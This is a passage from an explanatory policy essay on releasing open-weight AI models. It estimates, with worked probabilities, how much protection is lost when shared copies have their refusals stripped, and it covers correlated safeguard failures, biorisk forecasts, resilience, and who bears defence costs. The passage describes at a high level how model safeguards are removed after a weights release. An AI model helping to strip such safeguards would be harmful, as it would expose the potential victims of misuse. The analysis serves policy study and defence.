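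Some of these defensive uses don't require a model that can build exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, even though it never achieved a full takeover in Anthropic's tests. The case is good evidence for publishing models that can read and explain malicious code, but weaker evidence for publishing the more dangerous GLM-5.3.

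## How much the layers protect together, and the case for relying on each

Most proposals for open-weight models recommend combining several barriers, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody estimates how much protection each one adds. A rough calculation can show how much protection is lost when the model's own safeguard is removed, and how much the other barriers would have to improve to compensate, though it can't give the true risk of a release.

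### Multiplying the barriers

Suppose someone wants a model's help to break into a company and steal its data. They have to get past the model's refusals and filters, then the company's login controls, then the staff who watch the network for intruders. For each barrier, let *p* be the share of attackers who get past it, counting only those who got past the earlier ones. The chance that an attempt ends in a theft is the product:

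$$P = p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{login}} \times p_{\text{monitoring}}$$

With a closed model, the three chances might be 5%, 20% and 10%:

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

That is 1 in 1,000. Once the weights are public and someone has shared a copy without refusals, the model itself no longer stops anyone:

$$1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

The chance is now 1 in 50, or twenty times higher.

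The figures are only illustrative, and the factor of 20 assumes an attacker gives up when a closed model refuses to help, though many would carry on without it. If unaided attackers succeed 1 time in 200, the overall chance with a closed model is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 1 in 174, and releasing the weights makes theft only 3.5 times more likely. The model's safeguard therefore reduces the risk most when the model adds a lot to what attackers can already do.

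Multiplying the chances of passing each barrier also works only when the attacker has to pass them all. When any one of several routes will do, each extra route helps the attacker. If each DNA supplier fills 10% of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries two suppliers has a 19% chance of success, and one who tries ten has a 65% chance.

### More attempts, and help at several steps

An AI model can also increase the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An AI model that doubled all four would multiply the yearly damage by 16.

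Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of them, and none of the four quantities consistently accounted for most of the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Human experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies, and they expected a much larger increase in damage than language models playing the part of experts did. The estimates for the other eight came only from the models.

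The table continues the data-theft example, starting from 100 attempts a year. The last column shows how much login controls and monitoring would each need to improve to bring thefts back to one every ten years.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Attempts a year | Expected thefts a year | Each remaining barrier must let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | – |
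| Model's safeguard gone | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 | 4.5 times fewer |
| Attempts also rise tenfold | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 14 times fewer |
| Model also doubles the chance of passing each remaining barrier | 1 in 12.5 | 1,000 | 80 | 28 times fewer |

Even the smallest of these improvements would be hard for a town council to make. Login controls that stop 80% of attackers would have to stop 95.5%, and monitoring would have to go from 90% to 97.8%. With ten times as many attempts, the figures rise to 98.6% and 99.3%.

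### When barriers fail together

The calculation is much too optimistic if the barriers tend to fail at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is about keeping AI systems themselves from causing harm, but the arithmetic in its extreme example also applies here. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed in the same circumstances, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so they would protect no better than one.

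People who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A newer study it cites found a similar pattern in code from twelve AI models. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Companies that all use the same AI model to check their code could therefore miss the same flaws.

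Differences in skill between attackers have a similar effect. Suppose nine in ten attackers are novices, who pass each of two checks 5% of the time, and one in ten is an expert, who passes each check half the time. Each check alone would let through 9.5% of attackers, and 2.7% would pass both. That is three times the 0.9% predicted by multiplying the two separate rates, because more than half of the people who reach the second check are experts. Each *p* in the formula therefore has to be measured only among attackers who passed the earlier barriers.

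Extra layers can't reduce the chance of a breach below the chance of an event that defeats every layer at once, as *SAGE* (2026) proves for AI guardrails. If 1 attacker in 100 has an administrator's password that gets past both the login controls and the monitoring, improving those checks against ordinary attackers can't bring the chance of theft below 1 in 100. To lower it further, the company would have to fix the password problem, for example by requiring a physical key.

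Recovery can also fail when it depends on other systems that were damaged. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with good backups could face a similar delay if the attack also disabled the company that restores them.

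Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others may be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when they do. For example, a vaccine stockpile adds a lot of protection to DNA screening, because a false identity that deceives a supplier has no effect on the vaccine.

### Expert estimates for biology

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the effect of several barriers together. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

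| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The combined figure does not show how much of that protection would remain if the weights were public and only the screening were left.

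The experts' judgement of AI may also be unreliable. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after learning the results of the trial in which language models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. They also predicted that the chance of a large outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In the simple formula, a fivefold gain at one step multiplies the total by five, but a doubling makes sense if much of the danger comes from people who already have the skill.

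### Whether the main defences belong outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such probabilities mean much. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters have no comparable past events or precise models to work from, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the yearly chance of an epidemic. The objection matters less for the data-theft calculation, because a company can measure some of the inputs by hiring people to attack its network. Murray and colleagues also say that explicit numbers help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

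Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety can't be a property of the model alone, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. For example, only the sender knows whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud. They accept that refusals deter some casual users, but they want the main defences to be elsewhere, such as in email systems, web browsers and DNA suppliers. They recommend resilience, which means preparing now so that a later shock, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, does less damage.

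They also think that restricting models creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, so many computers ran Windows that a worm written for it could spread widely. If most applications relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model could similarly affect them all. A society that had relied on keeping a model secret would have few other defences if the weights leaked.

The argument about context is convincing for fraud and much of programming. It is weaker for biology, where a request for help with a particular dangerous virus is itself some evidence of risk, and where a developer can leave some of the knowledge out of the model.

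The more serious problem is that defenders may adapt too slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations take decades to adapt to a major technology. Open models recently took four to seven months to match the best closed ones in cyber ability. If hospitals and water companies take decades, their defences are unlikely to be ready when an open model catches up. Slow adoption could also hold attackers back, but a criminal gang has no regulator to satisfy and loses little if an experiment goes wrong. Murray and colleagues cite work suggesting that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders.

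Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to build resilience against AI risks as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but there is little evidence on how well most measures work against AI-assisted harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend DNA screening for biology, which is a sound idea, but suppliers often don't carry it out, as the test with the 1918 influenza sequence showed.

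Poorer countries generally have fewer defences, so losing the model's safeguard hurts them more. Suppose that in one country login controls let through 20% of attackers and monitoring misses 10% of those, while in a poorer country the figures are 60% and 50%. With a closed model whose safeguard lets through 5% of attempts, the chance of theft per attempt is 0.1% in the first country and 1.5% in the second. With public weights, it rises to 2% and 30%. Attackers may still prefer the richer country because there is more to steal, but they have less reason to once a model makes small thefts easy.

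These weaknesses make it risky to publish a dangerous model on the assumption that society will adapt in time. Resilience is still just as necessary, because weights may become public whatever a particular developer decides.

### Withholding a model that others can also build

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, is one of the best-known arguments for keeping some weights private. It argues that for some highly capable models, the risks of publishing the weights may exceed the benefits, and that developers can provide many of those benefits in other ways, such as supervised access for researchers. Withholding the weights keeps the model's safeguards as a layer of protection in every country, including those with few other protections. The argument is strongest where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

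But withholding works only if every developer of a comparable model does it. If each of *n* developers independently withholds a dangerous model with probability *q*, the chance that nobody publishes one is

$$q^n$$

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines in the United States have all published weights. If each of these eight companies independently had a 90% chance of withholding weights, the chance that all eight would do so would be only 43%. With three companies, it would be 73%.

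The release of gpt-oss shows how quickly one company can make another's caution irrelevant. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

The formula is probably too pessimistic about the most capable models, because fewer than eight companies will reach a new level of ability at the same time. The companies' decisions also aren't independent, which helps because the American and Chinese governments have authority over seven of the eight, and an agreement between the two could change most of the decisions at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stopping the spread of AI would take unprecedented international coordination, and that cheaper training will keep adding new developers.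 This is a strong objection to permanent withholding, but a weaker one to a delay of several months while defenders repair known flaws.

Restrictions may also concentrate power. Gomes argues that most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would depend more on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer specialised AI chips. Restrictions could also move use to places where nobody monitors it. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools.

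These examples show that people get round bans on chips and chatbots, but an employee who uses a banned chatbot is usually trying to get work done. People can't get a withheld model unless its weights have leaked or another company has built something similar. The concern about power also depends on how much developers withhold. Withholding a few of the most dangerous models for a time leaves a clinic or a small country with many others to use, but a general ban on open weights would not.

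### Better safeguards and faster defence

Casper and colleagues think that better technical safeguards for open models are possible and that researchers have neglected many of the problems. This work can be worth funding even if the safeguards are imperfect. If one developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, everyone who might suffer from misuse of that model gets some protection, including people in countries that can't afford much security. Defences outside the model, by contrast, have to work at thousands of separate suppliers and targets.

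Filtering a model's training data protects either nearly everyone or nearly no one, because once someone restores the missing knowledge, people can share the altered copy. If there is an even chance that nobody will do this in the model's first year, filtering halves the average risk for that year. But the actual risk will be close to one extreme or the other, so a government that plans for the average will be badly prepared if the filtering fails. Claims about safeguards have also often failed independent testing, and filtering suits few harms besides biological and chemical weapons.

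Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still think it is much too early to dismiss the research. They want developers to put as much effort into making open models safe as into releasing them. They also want stronger defences in society and stricter conditions for releasing more capable models. The combination is sensible because the three parts can fail for different reasons, but it needs a shared standard that doesn't yet exist.

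Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more weight on technology. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air against disease and more secure software. These work whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't require anyone to decide who is trustworthy enough to have AI.

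One objection is that a defensive tool may also help attackers, as a program that finds software flaws does. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But some defensive tools give attackers little help. For example, DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding software that translates old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, so the translated programs have fewer flaws to find.

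The other objection is that an invention protects nobody until people install it. Many open-source maintainers already get more reports of flaws than they can handle, so finding flaws faster wouldn't help them much. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin considered what to do if defence was not ready in time. He suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm and, if that was too weak, having a way to pause most of the world's large-scale AI hardware for a year or two.

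### Measuring how ready a country is

Anyone who relies on society's defences needs to know how good they are. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring a country's readiness for AI risks with indicators, which are facts that stand in for something harder to observe. They divide readiness into three parts:

| Part | What it means | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for biological and chemical attacks |
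|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services, number and severity of attacks | Population health, hospital capacity |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Security specialists, incident response, share of systems with patches | Emergency plans, trained responders, medical stockpiles |
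| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce the risk | Training for future specialists, security standards for infrastructure | DNA-order screening, long-term health planning |

An assessor chooses the risks and indicators, then fills them in from public statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement. The result can be a score or a label such as "high readiness".

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia but did not attempt an overall score. Australia did very well on disease surveillance but did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale. It had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia ranked in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index in 2024, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices that year. The two results probably differ because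 the index gives credit for laws and plans, which a government can have without carrying them out.

*No Place to Hide?* reviews how well different places could withstand global catastrophes, including pandemics and large cyberattacks. It finds Australia resilient across the widest range of scenarios, but concludes that no place is resilient to all of them and that even Australia depends on international trade and cooperation.

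The trial revealed several problems with the method. Much of the data was out of date, and Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline for judging whether a result was good enough. Nobody knows how much weight to give each indicator, either. Poorer countries, where readiness matters most, will often have less data, so their readiness will be hardest to measure.

Indicators also don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate how much the layers protect together. For example, the number of security specialists in a country doesn't show how many intruders they catch. Realistic tests, such as placing fictitious DNA orders or hiring hackers to attack a system, come closer because they measure how often the defences work. A government could use the indicators to find neglected areas and then test the defences there.

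Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to adjust their safeguards, for example by setting stricter refusals for less prepared countries. A company can do this on a hosted service, but not with public weights, which are the same everywhere.

### Who pays for the defences

A company that runs a closed model pays for the staff who watch for abuse and the computing its filters use. If it publishes the weights instead, much of the work of preventing misuse moves to banks, hospitals, DNA suppliers and the volunteers who maintain software, and victims bear the losses when those defences fail.

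A release can be worthwhile overall and still be unfair to the people who pay for it. Suppose a model is worth $100 to each of a million users and forces 50,000 small organisations to spend $1,000 each on security. The users gain $100 million, while the organisations lose $50 million without compensation. Some of the organisations would have needed better security anyway, so the cost caused by the release is smaller than $50 million and harder to prove.

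Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the possible cost of AI risks, so they have limited reason to spend on resilience. Other organisations underinvest too, because many of the benefits go to someone else. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, and a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI has $2 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

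*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a self-interested reason to spend more. Jackson, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, compares competition over AI to a marathon in which each accident or attack is extra weight to carry. A country that adopts AI later but handles the damage better could overtake one that started earlier. The argument is about a country's total gain, and Jackson acknowledges that some people may get the benefits while others bear the burdens.

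Making developers liable would move some of the cost back to them. But it would be hard to prove that one downloaded model caused a particular loss, and many victims could not realistically sue a foreign developer. Unlimited liability might also stop small developers from publishing even fairly harmless models.

Charging the institutions that can prevent the harm is often more practical. Britain made banks repay most victims of payment scams, and losses then fell, though banks can pass their costs on to customers. This approach would not work for a volunteer who maintains free software, or for a small public hospital that has no customers to charge. Public money is the obvious way to protect them, and a levy on large AI companies could supply some of it. But a national levy would not reach a foreign company that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the country.
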